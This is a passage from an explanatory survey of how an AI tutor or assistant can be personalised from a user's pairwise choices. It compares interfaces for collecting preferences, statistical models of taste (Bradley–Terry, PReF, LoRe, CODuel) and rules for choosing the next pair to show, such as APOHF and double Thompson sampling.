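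Rating one option at a time did worst. On the summaries, people who rated single options needed more rounds than those who chose between two, and they spent longer on each option. This supports asking for comparisons instead of scores, in a setting much closer to assistant tuning than robots and Atari games are.

The evidence for showing longer lists is weaker. Ranking several summaries took about as long per summary as choosing between two, but longer per round, and it didn't significantly reduce the number of rounds. Participants therefore read more and spent more time in total. Over the rounds, the summaries became shorter, in line with the instructions, but they came no closer to a human-written summary of the same article.

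Ou and colleagues recommend the ranking with distances, reporting that it led to a higher latent utility, as estimated by the system, than the other interfaces on both tasks. Their statistical estimates support this for photos but not for summaries, where the ranking with distances did not differ significantly from the two plainer rankings and scored significantly lower than the choice between two options. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the ranking with distances and the choice between two options on either task. People tuning photos felt they had given clearer feedback with the distances, by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, but people tuning summaries felt no such difference.

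The estimated utilities are also a doubtful way to compare interfaces, because they have no natural zero or unit and the system infers them from different kinds of answers in each interface. A cautious estimate stays close to its starting value when there is little data, so an interface that collects more data per round could show higher utilities even if its users were no happier.

There is still a sensible argument for the recommendation, because a ranking alone shows that one summary is better than another, but not whether both are poor. A labelled scale also lets the system compare a summary from round three with one from round seven, even though the user never saw them together. Ou and colleagues therefore prefer the interface with the scale when the system can ask only a few times, and the choice between two options when quick decisions matter more, although the scale brings back the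 problem of drift.

When tuning an assistant, long lists also have the sampling problem. Ranking four answers to one question settles six pairs. Showing four answers as two pairs settles only two, but the pairs can cover two different questions. If the student's favourite tutor changes with the kind of question, the second question may be more useful than the four extra comparisons. Reading time also depends on the task, since four summaries of a news article are much quicker to read than four explanations of a proof.

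In this study, people who couldn't record a tie when ranking summaries chose "I don't know" significantly more often than people who could. Without a tie button, some people seem to use "I don't know" to mean "these are equal", and the system can't tell which they meant. The study's system discarded both ties and "I don't know" answers because its method of choosing new settings couldn't use them. Ou and colleagues suggest that a future system could treat ties as a sign to search elsewhere.

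### Time, fatigue and careless choices

The graduate students who checked the language-model judges took about an hour to make 12 comparisons, or five minutes each. At that rate, ten rounds would take 50 minutes, and the 41 comparisons in the example above would take almost three and a half hours. The graduate students were comparing code on seven qualities, though the researchers had picked comparisons that were easy to judge. A student who only has to say which explanation she prefers would be faster.

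In the six-interface study, typical sessions ran from about 20 minutes to an hour, judging by payments of £3 to £9 at £9 an hour. Each session included three summaries or three photos. That much time is perhaps acceptable for an assistant someone will use every day, but not for a single summary.

Ou and colleagues collected data from 635 people and kept 360. The 43% they excluded were not all careless, since reasons for exclusion included inconsistent personal details and taking part twice. On the text task, they required more than three seconds per round, reasoning that nobody could read a summary in less. A tuning system could similarly ignore choices that arrive faster than anyone could read the answers. Someone tuning their own assistant also has more reason to pay attention than a paid participant.

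Neither study measured whether people's choices became less reliable as they went on, which is the central question about fatigue. A tuning system could check by showing an early pair again near the end, with the sides swapped. If the student reverses her choice, she may be tired, careless or inclined to pick one side of the screen, or her criteria may have changed. One reversal wouldn't be enough to identify the cause, but frequent reversals would be a good reason to stop.

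### Asking open questions

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. If the student could explain what she dislikes about Tutor A, one sentence might give as much information as many rounds of choices. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can get such explanations by interviewing the user, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). They used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so their experiments are evidence about the idea more than about what current models can do.

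Each of the 388 participants had five minutes to express their views on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. In the GATE conditions, the model used the conversation so far to write the next question, which was an open question, a yes-or-no question or an invented example to judge, depending on the condition. The other participants wrote a description of their preferences without help, except for some in the article task, who labelled real articles. All the participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgments from what they had written.

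Li and colleagues scored each method by how much and how quickly the predictions improved over the five minutes. Open questions did better than self-written descriptions for articles and email addresses, and about as well for the moral question. They also did better than labelling articles. Part of the advantage was speed, since accuracy at the end of the five minutes often did not differ significantly. When GPT-4o made the predictions from the same conversations, open questions still did better for articles but worse for email addresses. Participants generally found the interview no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so.

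For tuning a tutor, an open answer has two advantages over a click. The student can name a quality that none of the candidates has, and the system can put her answer almost directly into a system prompt. If she writes "let me try before you explain", the system can create Tutor C without waiting for that variation to appear by chance. But an open answer is only useful if she can describe what she wants.

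Later work has tried to improve the questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) reviews STaR-GATE, which trains a model to ask for more information when a task is ambiguous. Dou and Liu (2025) say in *TO-GATE* that models trained this way still ask irrelevant questions. Their method looks for good sequences of questions and trains a separate component to turn the user's replies into a final answer. They report a 9.32% improvement on standard tests.

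People also differ in how they like to be questioned. A user study in *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) suggested that reactions to a system's questions varied more between users than between tasks. As participants gained experience, they began to form preferences about how they were questioned. A three-day follow-up trial had only three participants. If the pattern holds, a tuning system may have to learn whether a user would rather click or talk.

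### Choosing between described features

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, kept the pairwise choice but changed what the user chooses between. Their system, OPEN, was an early attempt to combine a language model with a statistical model of the user's taste. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
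2. A statistical model keeps a range of plausible weights for each feature, wider for those that GPT-4 ranked as important.
3. The system forms options that each combine two features, which gives 45 options and 990 possible pairs. It picks the pair whose answer it expects to be most informative.
4. GPT-4 turns the pair into an ordinary question, with an invented example article for each option.
5. The user picks A or B, and the system updates the weights with the Bradley–Terry formula.

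The user still provides one click per question, but each click is now a choice between named features, so it affects the predictions for every article that has them. In the tutoring example, a choice between "brief, with a worked example" and "detailed, with a question first" would affect the predictions for every tutor with any of those four qualities. This would also ease the sampling problem, because the student would be judging a description of the tutor's general behaviour. The risk is that she likes the description but not the tutor. For example, a question before every explanation may sound appealing but become annoying by the tenth time.

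Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on news recommendations, with about 40 people per condition, and each person answered questions for five minutes. They then predicted which article each person would choose in 15 pairs from the New York Times. OPEN's predictions improved more over the five minutes than those of any alternative. When GPT-4 predicted the choices from a record of the same kind of questions and answers, it did worse than the statistical model.

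The study also compares open questions directly with pairwise ones, which the GATE experiments did not. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions did far better than pairwise questions, including those OPEN selected. OPEN came out ahead overall only because the statistical model, which couldn't process free text, made better use of the pairwise answers than GPT-4 did. Current language models interpret text much better than GPT-4 did, so open questions may now compare more favourably.

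Handa and colleagues also asked users to rank the ten features by importance and used these rankings to predict their choices. The predictions were worse than those from the weights OPEN had learned from users' choices. A user may know that brevity matters more to her than tone without knowing how much tone she would give up for it, and choices between combinations of features reveal that trade-off.

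All the conclusions come from one subject. The list of ten features stays fixed throughout, so the questions are also limited to what those features cover.

### Learning from edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues point out in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) that people rarely see two answers side by side outside an experiment. A writing assistant normally produces one draft, and the user corrects it before sending it. In one of their examples, a user turns a paragraph about the history of farming into three short bullet points. The edit shows what was wrong with the draft and what the user wanted instead, even though nobody asked for feedback.

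One method infers a preference from the user's past edits, applies it to the next draft, and measures how much the user changes that draft. The aim is to keep total editing low. The method did better than the comparison methods on two writing tasks, but GPT-4 simulated the user, and the paper leaves tests with real people for later.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, follow up this work by training the model's weights. They point out that one edit provides three kinds of information:

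- The edited text is an example of a good answer, which the model can learn to imitate.
- The user prefers the edited text to the original, which gives a pairwise choice.
- The amount of editing measures how far the original fell short, which a plain choice doesn't record.

Each way of learning from edits has its own weakness. For example, if the user fixes only the worst sentence, the edited text is better than the original but still not good, so a model that imitates it learns to write mediocre answers. Treating the edit as a choice between the two texts avoids this mistake. Misra and colleagues prove that which kind of learning works best depends on the user, the data and the model.

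They therefore train several versions of the assistant, each in a different way. During use, the system tries the versions in turn and increasingly uses the one whose drafts need the least editing. The user never sees the versions side by side. In tests on tasks adapted from the 2024 paper, again with simulated users, the combination did better than learning from any one kind of information.

Edits also come from real work rather than artificial test questions. They suit emails and code, which the user has to use. But the student has no reason to rewrite her tutor's explanation, however poor, since she only needs to understand it. Even a writer may send a mediocre draft unchanged because fixing it is too much trouble, and the system then records no edits, just as it would for a perfect draft.

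## How taste is inferred from choices

The simplest way to predict how much the student will like an answer she hasn't seen is to score every candidate on a few features, such as brevity, and estimate from her choices how much each feature matters to her.

Suppose four new tutors differ only in brevity and warmth, and each quality is either high (1) or low (−1). A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

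u = w₁ × brevity + w₂ × warmth

The features are the same for every user, while the weights describe this student. Say her true weights are 1 for brevity and −0.5 for warmth, which the system doesn't know. Her utilities are then:

| Tutor | Brevity | Warmth | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| C | −1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The student picks B over A. Both are brief, so only warmth can explain her choice, and the weight on warmth is probably negative. She then picks A over C. Both are warm, so the weight on brevity is probably positive. The system therefore ranks B first of the four, even though she has never seen D.

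This result took a little luck. With utility gaps of 1 and 2, she picks B over A with probability 0.73 and A over C with probability 0.88, so she makes both choices with probability 0.73 × 0.88, or about 0.64. In another 24% of cases she picks A both times, and the system wrongly infers that she likes warmth. In the remaining 12%, it infers that she wants long answers.

With more features and more choices, the system can't reason through the pairs one at a time. It searches instead for the weights that minimise the logistic loss:

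loss = Σ log(1 + e^−(u_chosen − u_rejected))

Each of her choices adds one term to the sum, the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives that choice. The term is 0.13 if the weights score the chosen answer 2 points above the other and 2.13 if they score it 2 points below, so one confident mistake adds about as much to the sum as 17 confident successes. For a linear model, this calculation is standard logistic regression and takes a computer almost no time.

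### What the choices leave open

The loss for the student's two choices has no minimum. Weights of 1 and −1 give a loss of 0.25, weights of 10 and −10 give almost zero, and larger weights always fit better because none of her choices contradict them. If a user always answers consistently, her choices show the direction of each preference but not its strength.

The usual remedy is to add a penalty for large weights, (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²). The estimates for the student are 0.52 and −0.52 with λ = 1, and 1.32 and −1.32 with λ = 0.1, so the designer's choice of λ determines how strong her preferences appear.

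Inconsistent answers make it possible to estimate how strong a preference is. A student who picks B over A in 73 of 100 comparisons has a utility gap of about 1, while one who picks B every time could have a gap of 5 or 50. But consistency also depends on how carefully the student reads, so a careless student with strong tastes can produce the same record as a careful one with weak tastes.

The strength matters when the system weighs her taste against something else, as T-POP does when it balances predicted reward against the language model's probabilities. The strength doesn't affect the ranking of the four tutors.

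The two choices also don't show how much each quality matters relative to the other. The penalised estimates give brevity and warmth weights of equal size, although brevity matters twice as much to her. Comparing A with D would help, because A has the brevity she likes and D has the coolness she likes. If she picks A, brevity probably matters more to her.

Choices are also ambiguous when qualities occur together. If every brief candidate also uses bullet points, no number of choices will show which of the two the user likes. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) calls this the problem of preference attribution.

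### More flexible models

In a linear model, more of a quality is always better or always worse, so a single weight on brevity can't represent the student's preference for medium-length answers. Warmth also matters equally in short and long answers. A designer can add features to cover such cases, but has to anticipate them.

A Gaussian process assumes only that similar candidates have similar utilities, so it needs no weights. The designer supplies a kernel, a formula for how closely the utilities of two candidates should agree given the distance between them. Each choice then raises the estimates for the chosen candidate and its neighbours relative to those for the rejected one. The model also gives the uncertainty of each estimate, which is greatest for candidates far from those the user has compared.

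In the linear model, a choice of B over A is equally good evidence about the choice between C and D, since both pairs differ only in warmth. A Gaussian process treats the two preferences as related but separate. With a common kernel, the correlation between the two utility gaps is 0.61 if the designer expects utility to change slowly with the features (a length scale of 2), and 0.14 if they expect it to change faster (a length scale of 1). The system can therefore learn that the student dislikes warmth in short answers but likes it in long ones, though it needs more choices to do so.

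The number of choices needed grows with the number of features. In *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026) use a Gaussian process to guide an image generator towards a picture the user has in mind. They argue that one pairwise choice only distinguishes between two halves of the space of possible images, so searching a large space takes too many choices. Their system instead shows several images at once and searches over a small number of settings.

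Neural networks can learn features directly from the text of the answers. This approach requires the fewest assumptions about the shape of a user's taste but the most data. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues trained a separate network for each simulated user. Each network needed about 25 times as many choices as their own method to predict equally well.

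### Borrowing from earlier users

The method of Shenfeld and colleagues, PReF, combines a neural network with a linear model. One student's choices are too few to train a network, but the choices of many earlier users may be enough. The network learns a handful of shared reward functions from them, and each user's utility is a weighted sum of these functions:

r(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + λ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λ_Jφ_J(x, y)

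Here x is the request, y is the answer, the φ's are the shared functions and the λ's are the user's own weights. For a new user, the system keeps the functions fixed and fits only the weights, using the penalised logistic loss described above. In one experiment, using more than six functions brought little improvement.

The shared functions aren't unique, because the system could blend them into a different set and adjust everyone's weights to compensate without changing any prediction. A weight of 0.8 on the third function therefore means nothing by itself. Some directions can still be interpreted. When Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe the main ones, its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which resembled the preferences they had given their simulated users.

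Reportedly, 10 to 20 questions are enough to determine a new user's weights. Most of the evidence comes from users simulated by language models, each with two preferences drawn from seven opposed pairs, such as wordy or concise. A judge model rated the personalised answers better than unpersonalised ones 77% of the time after five choices, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. The improvement levels off between ten and 20 choices, as claimed, but a user with only two clear-cut preferences is an easy case.

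In another test, 28 volunteers each compared pairs of answers to 30 requests. The system estimated each volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging, especially since the shared functions came from simulated users. But no volunteer saw answers adapted to somebody else's weights, so the preference could reflect changes that most people would have liked rather than a personal fit.

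Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use the same kind of weighted sum but require that no weight be negative and that the weights add up to one. They tested LoRe on PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and gave feedback on the answers. They reported that, after learning from about four choices by each new user, LoRe predicted 71% of those users' further choices correctly, compared with 61% for a single reward model shared by everybody.

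That result hasn't held up. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a bug in the code released with LoRe. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks, and the model could tell which answer had been chosen from the punctuation. When they fixed the bug, accuracy in their run fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general reward model that LoRe starts from. They link the higher published figures to the bug, citing private correspondence with Bose and colleagues.

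Two other groups have compared LoRe with a single shared model on PRISM. The table gives accuracy on new users' choices:

| Tested by | One model for everybody | LoRe | Best personal method tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Cai and colleagues | 64.2% | 63.1% | 65.2% |
| Lee and colleagues | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes the best method in the second row. The method learns a good starting point for the weights. In training, it adjusts the weights to a small part of an earlier user's choices, checks the result on the rest, and moves the starting point so that the next adjustment works better. It beats the shared model by one percentage point, or by 0.7 points when it starts from the older reward model that most of the competing methods used.

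The best method in the third row comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026). It represents a user by a range of plausible preferences, which narrows as the user makes more choices. The gain in accuracy is again small, but the predicted probabilities are more reliable. On PRISM, they differed from the actual success rate by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the shared model. Lee and colleagues also tested PReF on artificial users whose tastes were mixtures of ten existing reward models. When these users were very diverse, PReF correctly predicted 94% of choices for users it had trained on but only 81% for new users, compared with the shared model's 91% for new users.

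### Does the personal part help?

Several of these methods can be understood as starting with an average user and adding a correction. *Personalize at Test Time*, a 2026 paper on image generation, gives each user a shared set of weights plus a personal deviation, and assumes in advance that deviations are modest. This assumption works like the earlier penalty, except that it pulls the estimate towards the average user instead of towards zero. Suppose earlier students had an average weight of 0.6 on warmth. With λ = 1, the student's choice of B over A would then bring her estimate down to −0.2, compared with −0.52 when the system knows nothing about other students. More choices like it would move her estimate further from the average.

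Eldagla and colleagues used the same split to measure what the personal part contributes. Their data came from 200 users in Community Alignment, a large multi-country collection of choices, with a median of 225 choices each. Their model predicted new choices three percentage points more accurately than the general reward model it started from. Setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the improvement came from the shared part. For 60 further users, fitting a deviation to five choices made predictions 1.2 points less accurate than using the average. With more choices, up to 50, the personal version matched the average but never beat it.

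The method can find personal tastes when they exist. In a test on artificial users whose assigned preferences often conflicted, each user's own weights predicted 91% of choices, while a single set of weights for everyone predicted 52%. The method also recovered preferences that the researchers had planted in the PRISM data.

Real people may still have individual tastes that these results did not detect. The model scored answers using the internal activations of a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and those activations may contain little information about qualities that people disagree on. PRISM participants also chose between answers from different language models. Some of those answers were probably better by almost anyone's standards, which can hide differences in taste. In a tuning loop, the candidates can be chosen to differ in qualities that people disagree on. Still, these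 results are a good reason to compare any personal model with the average one before using it.

Averages can also hide people whom a model serves badly. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, even their own method was right only about 38% of the time for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, which is worse than guessing. Part of this is chance, because a group picked for its low scores will always include some that were low by bad luck. But the average is also a poor starting point for a student with unusual tastes.

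Whether the weights can be negative also matters for such a student. LoRe's can't be, so with one shared function it can't represent two users who want opposite things. On the artificial users of Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe scored 51% with one function, while their own model, which allows negative weights, scored 89%. LoRe caught up once it had two functions, presumably because one could give high scores to what the other scored low.

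### Learning from earlier students

Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, study almost exactly the tutoring example. Their benchmark, TutorDuel, has six personas:

- a rigorous prover
- a tutor who uses worked examples
- a Socratic guide
- a tutor who uses intuition and analogy
- a concise cheat-sheet
- a patient step-by-step coach

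Students arrive one after another, and each asks 24 questions. For each question, the system picks two personas and the student chooses between their answers. The system starts with no data, so later students can benefit only from earlier students' choices.

A linear model with seven weights represents each student's taste. Six of the weights, one per persona, measure how much the student likes that persona regardless of the question. The seventh multiplies a separate language model's score for how well a persona suits the question. With the same weights, a student can therefore prefer the prover for a definition and the step-by-step coach for a calculation.

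The accompanying algorithm, CODuel, works as follows:

1. For the first students, it learns from each one alone, starting from weights near zero.
2. After each session, it fits a description of how weights vary across all the students so far, made up of several overlapping clusters.
3. A new student starts from this description, called a prior. Each choice updates the estimates within the clusters and shifts belief towards those that predicted the choice well.
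4. CODuel uses the prior only while it has been predicting earlier students' choices better than learning from each student alone. This protects a new student if the others turn out to have nothing in common with her.

Puech and colleagues count the regret of both displayed answers. Since the two personas must differ, even a system that knew the student perfectly would have some regret. They subtract this unavoidable part and report how much of the remainder, the excess regret, each method removes compared with showing random pairs. The table covers three groups of 350 students, none of them used in designing the method:

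| Method | Eight written profiles | Combined traits | Combined traits and quirks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same two personas for everybody | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| Learning from each student alone | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Best weights for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Here the personal part clearly helps, and so does borrowing from other students' data. Borrowing helps more as more students arrive. In the last quarter of each run, CODuel had 27% to 31% less excess regret per student than learning from each student alone.

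Puech and colleagues also examined what information about earlier students CODuel needs. A single broad cluster worked as well as several, so CODuel didn't have to sort students into types. But a single narrow cluster, which assumes that everyone is close to the average, raised excess regret by 9% to 30% on the three groups. The prior therefore needs to include how much students differ and which preferences tend to go together, as well as what the average student likes.

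All the students were simulated by a language model, gpt-6-luna, which read each student's profile and chose as that student would. Two of the researchers made the same judgments on 204 comparisons. The model agreed with them 74% and 73% of the time, and they agreed with each other 70% of the time, which reasonably supports using the model to read profiles. But the profiles give every student definite tastes and the personas differ sharply, so this is close to the best case for personal tuning. The PRISM results are closer to the worst case. A test with real students choosing between the six personas would show which result is closer to what happens in practice.

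### Putting taste into words

A list of weights is hard for the student to check. If the system instead describes her inferred tastes in words, she can read and correct the description, which can also be used directly in a system prompt.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turn choices into a short list of principles, such as "select the more polite output". Their method has five steps:

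1. A language model looks at each choice and proposes principles that could explain it.
2. The system groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the choices, and the system counts how often it gives the right answer, the wrong answer or none.
5. The system drops principles that don't help or rarely apply, and keeps the best few.

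They tested the lists by having a language model use them to predict choices it hadn't seen. On a set of typical human preferences, the model did about as well with principles learned from 65 choices as without them, but there was little room to improve. They then reversed all the choices to imitate someone who wants the opposite of what most people want. GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed choices rose from 27% without the principles to 66% with them. Principles are therefore most useful when a user's taste conflicts with the model's default judgments.

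There is less evidence for individual users. Findeis and colleagues wrote a list of three principles for each of two Chatbot Arena users, who had made 9 and 12 choices. Each list improved predictions for its own user but worked poorly for the other. However, they tested each list on the same choices they had derived it from, so the result shows that the principles can describe a user's past choices, but not that they can predict new ones.

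Some principles are too specific to be useful. For example, one principle from the run of the method in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) was to prefer the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. By default, the method drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of the choices, but with only nine choices, a principle that applies to just one passes.

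Even sensible principles, such as "be brief" and "give a worked example", can conflict, and the list has no weights to show which takes priority. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, applied the same principles in two ways: giving the whole list to a language model, and counting one vote per principle. The two methods gave the same result on only 73% of choices. A list that works with one assistant may therefore produce different behaviour in another.

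SynthesizeMe, the method of Ryan and colleagues, writes a description of the user, called a persona, instead of a list of rules. A language model first guesses which answer the user preferred in each past pair and explains why. The system discards explanations that led to a wrong guess, then keeps the set that best predicts choices it held back. The model then writes the persona from these explanations. Finally, the system selects past choices to show alongside the persona as examples.

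Ryan and colleagues tested this on users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM, most of whom had made only 5 to 25 choices. They deliberately kept pairs on which several judge models disagreed, so all the accuracies are low. With Llama 3.3, a model of 70 billion weights, the results on unseen choices were:

| Basis for the prediction | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No information about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
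| Persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Reward model trained on many users' choices | 71.5% | 63.5% |

On this model, the whole gain came from the examples and none from the readable personas. Personas did better on a model with 8 billion weights, where a persona alone raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 53.7% to 59.2%, although the margin of error was about four points. The reward model in the last row predicted best, even though it used no information about the individual user, and adding personas to it made no clear difference. On Chatbot Arena, each additional choice improved SynthesizeMe's accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points.

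Stronger judges may gain less from SynthesizeMe. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly predicted 68.1% of the Chatbot Arena choices without it and 66.4% with it. On PRISM, SynthesizeMe raised Gemini's accuracy from 56.5% to 57.8%. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained the model on the public Chatbot Arena data, in which case a description of the user would add little.

They also compared the personas with what PRISM participants had written about the assistant they wanted. A language model judged that a persona matched the right participant's wishes 56% of the time, and a random participant's 46% to 47% of the time. Most of what the personas contain must therefore be true of many people, and only a little is specific to one. A student shown such a description might well agree with it, but her agreement would be weak evidence that the system had understood her. Her corrections, pointing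 out what is wrong or missing, would give the system more information, but neither Findeis and colleagues nor Ryan and colleagues tested how much such corrections improve the predictions.

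## How the next pair is selected

Once the system has estimated the student's taste, it has to choose which two candidates to show her next. Drawing both at random wastes many of her answers. A pool of 20 candidates makes 190 possible pairs, and only 19 of them include the best candidate, so in ten random rounds she would see it about once. Another 45 pairs, almost a quarter, contain only candidates from the worse half. Random pairs also repeat questions she has effectively answered. If she has picked the shorter answer every time, she will probably do so again when shown another pair that differs only in length.

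Such answers can still be useful. In a linear model, a choice between two poor tutors can provide as much information about the student's weights as a choice between two good ones that differ in the same way. But the student has to read two poor responses to make that choice, and how much that matters depends on the aim.

### Finding the best candidate or showing good ones

The system can choose pairs either to find the best candidate by the end, even if it shows the user poor ones along the way, or to show her good candidates throughout. The first approach suits a setup session before the student's course begins, while the second suits tuning during ordinary use, when every pair answers a question she needs help with.

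Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, state these aims formally for dueling bandits. They split the second in two, according to whether a round counts as a loss when only one of the candidates shown is the best:

| Aim | What a round costs | Pair to show once a champion emerges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-arm identification | The same for every pair | None, if the evidence is strong enough to stop |
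| Low weak regret | Nothing if either candidate is the best | The champion and a challenger |
| Low strong regret | Nothing only if both are the best | The champion and itself |

Weak regret suits a student who reads both answers and learns from the better one, while strong regret suits one who resents the time she spends on the worse answer. Comparing the champion with itself provides no information about the other candidates, so keeping strong regret low in practice means ending the comparisons and letting her use the tutor.

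Wang and Ding's method begins with knockout tournaments that find a probable winner, then continues differently for each aim. They prove that the expected number of comparisons the method needs to find the best candidate grows at most in proportion to the number of candidates and, apart from a logarithmic factor, to 1/Δ², where Δ is how far the most evenly matched pair is from a 50–50 split. If that pair splits 60 to 40, Δ is 0.1 and 1/Δ² is 100. The method treats candidates as unrelated, so it has to show the user every one. No user would go through hundreds of personas this way, so rules for large pools use the fitted utility to judge candidates the user hasn't seen.

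### An optimistic challenger

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, introduced an early rule of this kind for system prompts and other instructions. Their method, APOHF, repeats four steps:

1. It trains a small neural network on all the choices so far. The network predicts a utility h(x) for each prompt x from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning.
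2. The prompt with the highest h(x) becomes the champion.
3. The prompt with the highest value of h(x) + ν · s(x) becomes the challenger.
4. The user sees an answer from each prompt and picks one.

The term s(x) measures how uncertain the system is about x relative to the champion. It is large when x differs from the champion in ways that earlier pairs haven't covered, and ν sets the weight given to this uncertainty. The challenger is therefore the prompt with the highest optimistic estimate. T-POP's uncertainty bonus applies the same idea to single tokens.

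Suppose Tutor B is the champion, with a predicted utility of 1. Tutor A has a predicted utility of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.2, while Tutor C has a predicted utility of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.8. Each tutor's total is its predicted utility plus ν times its uncertainty. With ν = 1, the totals for A and C are 1.1 and 1.3, so Tutor C becomes the challenger. With ν = 0.6, they are 1.02 and 0.98, so the less uncertain Tutor A becomes the challenger. With ν = 0, the champion would be selected again.

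The experiments used simulated choices instead of human feedback. In the main one, APOHF searched for instructions for 30 simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word. Lin and colleagues measured how accurately a language model performed the task under each instruction, used this accuracy as the instruction's utility, and drew the simulated choice from the Bradley–Terry formula. Because accuracy runs from 0 to 1, a perfect instruction would beat a useless one only 73% of the time under the formula as they give it. In two further tests, the utility came from similarity to a target image in one and from a reward model trained on many people's choices in the other.

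APOHF found better instructions than random search, a linear version of the method and a version of Double Thompson sampling. Some searches took many choices. When the task was to name the larger of two animals, the best instruction's accuracy rose from 30% to 55% after 60 choices and to 100% after 120. Replacing the selection rule with random pairs made the results significantly worse, and so did setting ν to 0. Raising ν to 10 did little harm, because the champion is still shown however strange the challenger is. As Lin and colleagues made the simulated choices noisier, APOHF's lead shrank until all the methods performed alike, so a clever selection rule helps least when a user often picks the answer she likes less.

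### Random draws of plausible tastes

Thompson sampling handles uncertainty about the user's tastes by drawing one plausible set of tastes at random and acting as if it were correct. Double Thompson sampling does this twice, once to choose each candidate in the pair.

Suppose the student's choices show clearly that she likes brevity but leave open whether she likes warmth. The system first draws weights of 0.9 for brevity and −0.4 for warmth, which make the brief, cool tutor the best. It then draws 0.8 and 0.2, which make the brief, warm tutor the best. She chooses between these two, which helps show whether she likes warmth. A long-winded tutor would appear only if the system drew a negative weight for brevity, which her earlier choices have made unlikely. If the same tutor is best under both draws, the system can draw again.

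The original version, from Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, has no model of utility. It keeps a count of wins for every pair and works as follows:

1. It sets aside candidates that are very unlikely to beat the most others.
2. For each pair, it draws a plausible win probability from a beta distribution, which is wide when the pair has met rarely and narrow when it has met often.
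3. The remaining candidate that beats the most others in this draw goes first.
4. The system makes new draws for how each candidate would do against the first one, leaving out any that it already knows to be better. The candidate with the highest draw goes second.

If C has beaten A in three of four comparisons, C comes out ahead in about 81% of draws, so A still has a chance of being selected. After 30 wins in 40, C comes out ahead in 99.9%. Exploration decreases as evidence accumulates, without needing a setting like ν. The original rule can also pair a candidate with itself, which keeps strong regret low. The Prompt Duel Optimizer uses this rule but excludes such pairs.

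Wu and colleagues compared double Thompson sampling with random pairs on four kinds of factual question, starting from 50 prompts. Double Thompson sampling found better prompts sooner on all four, though each round consisted of 50 comparisons by a language model. They also tested how much the judge matters, using pools of 20 prompts for reasoning tasks. With a perfect judge, which always picked the more accurate prompt, the rule found the best prompt by the fourth round. With Llama 3.3 as the judge, the leading prompt on a geometry task stayed around sixth to eighth best, because the model often couldn't tell which answer was right, and choosing different pairs can't make up for that.

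Double Thompson sampling serves the second aim, showing good candidates, but a researcher could learn less from it. In *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits*, Saxena, Chen and Liu (2021) simulated educational experiments with three or five versions of the teaching material. The rule showed the best version to nearly every student, but choosing pairs at random took fewer students to establish which versions differed. When all the versions were equally good, the rule also produced more false findings of a difference. The loss of information matters less to a student choosing a tutor, because Saxena and colleagues averaged over every pair, including pairs of losing versions, and she doesn't need to know which of two rejected tutors is worse. The false findings matter more to her, since a tutor that seems to have won may be no better than the rest.

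### Expected loss against expected information

ID-TAP, from Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Persona*, also keeps the candidate with the highest predicted utility as champion. Its challenger is the persona with the smallest value of

Δ² / g

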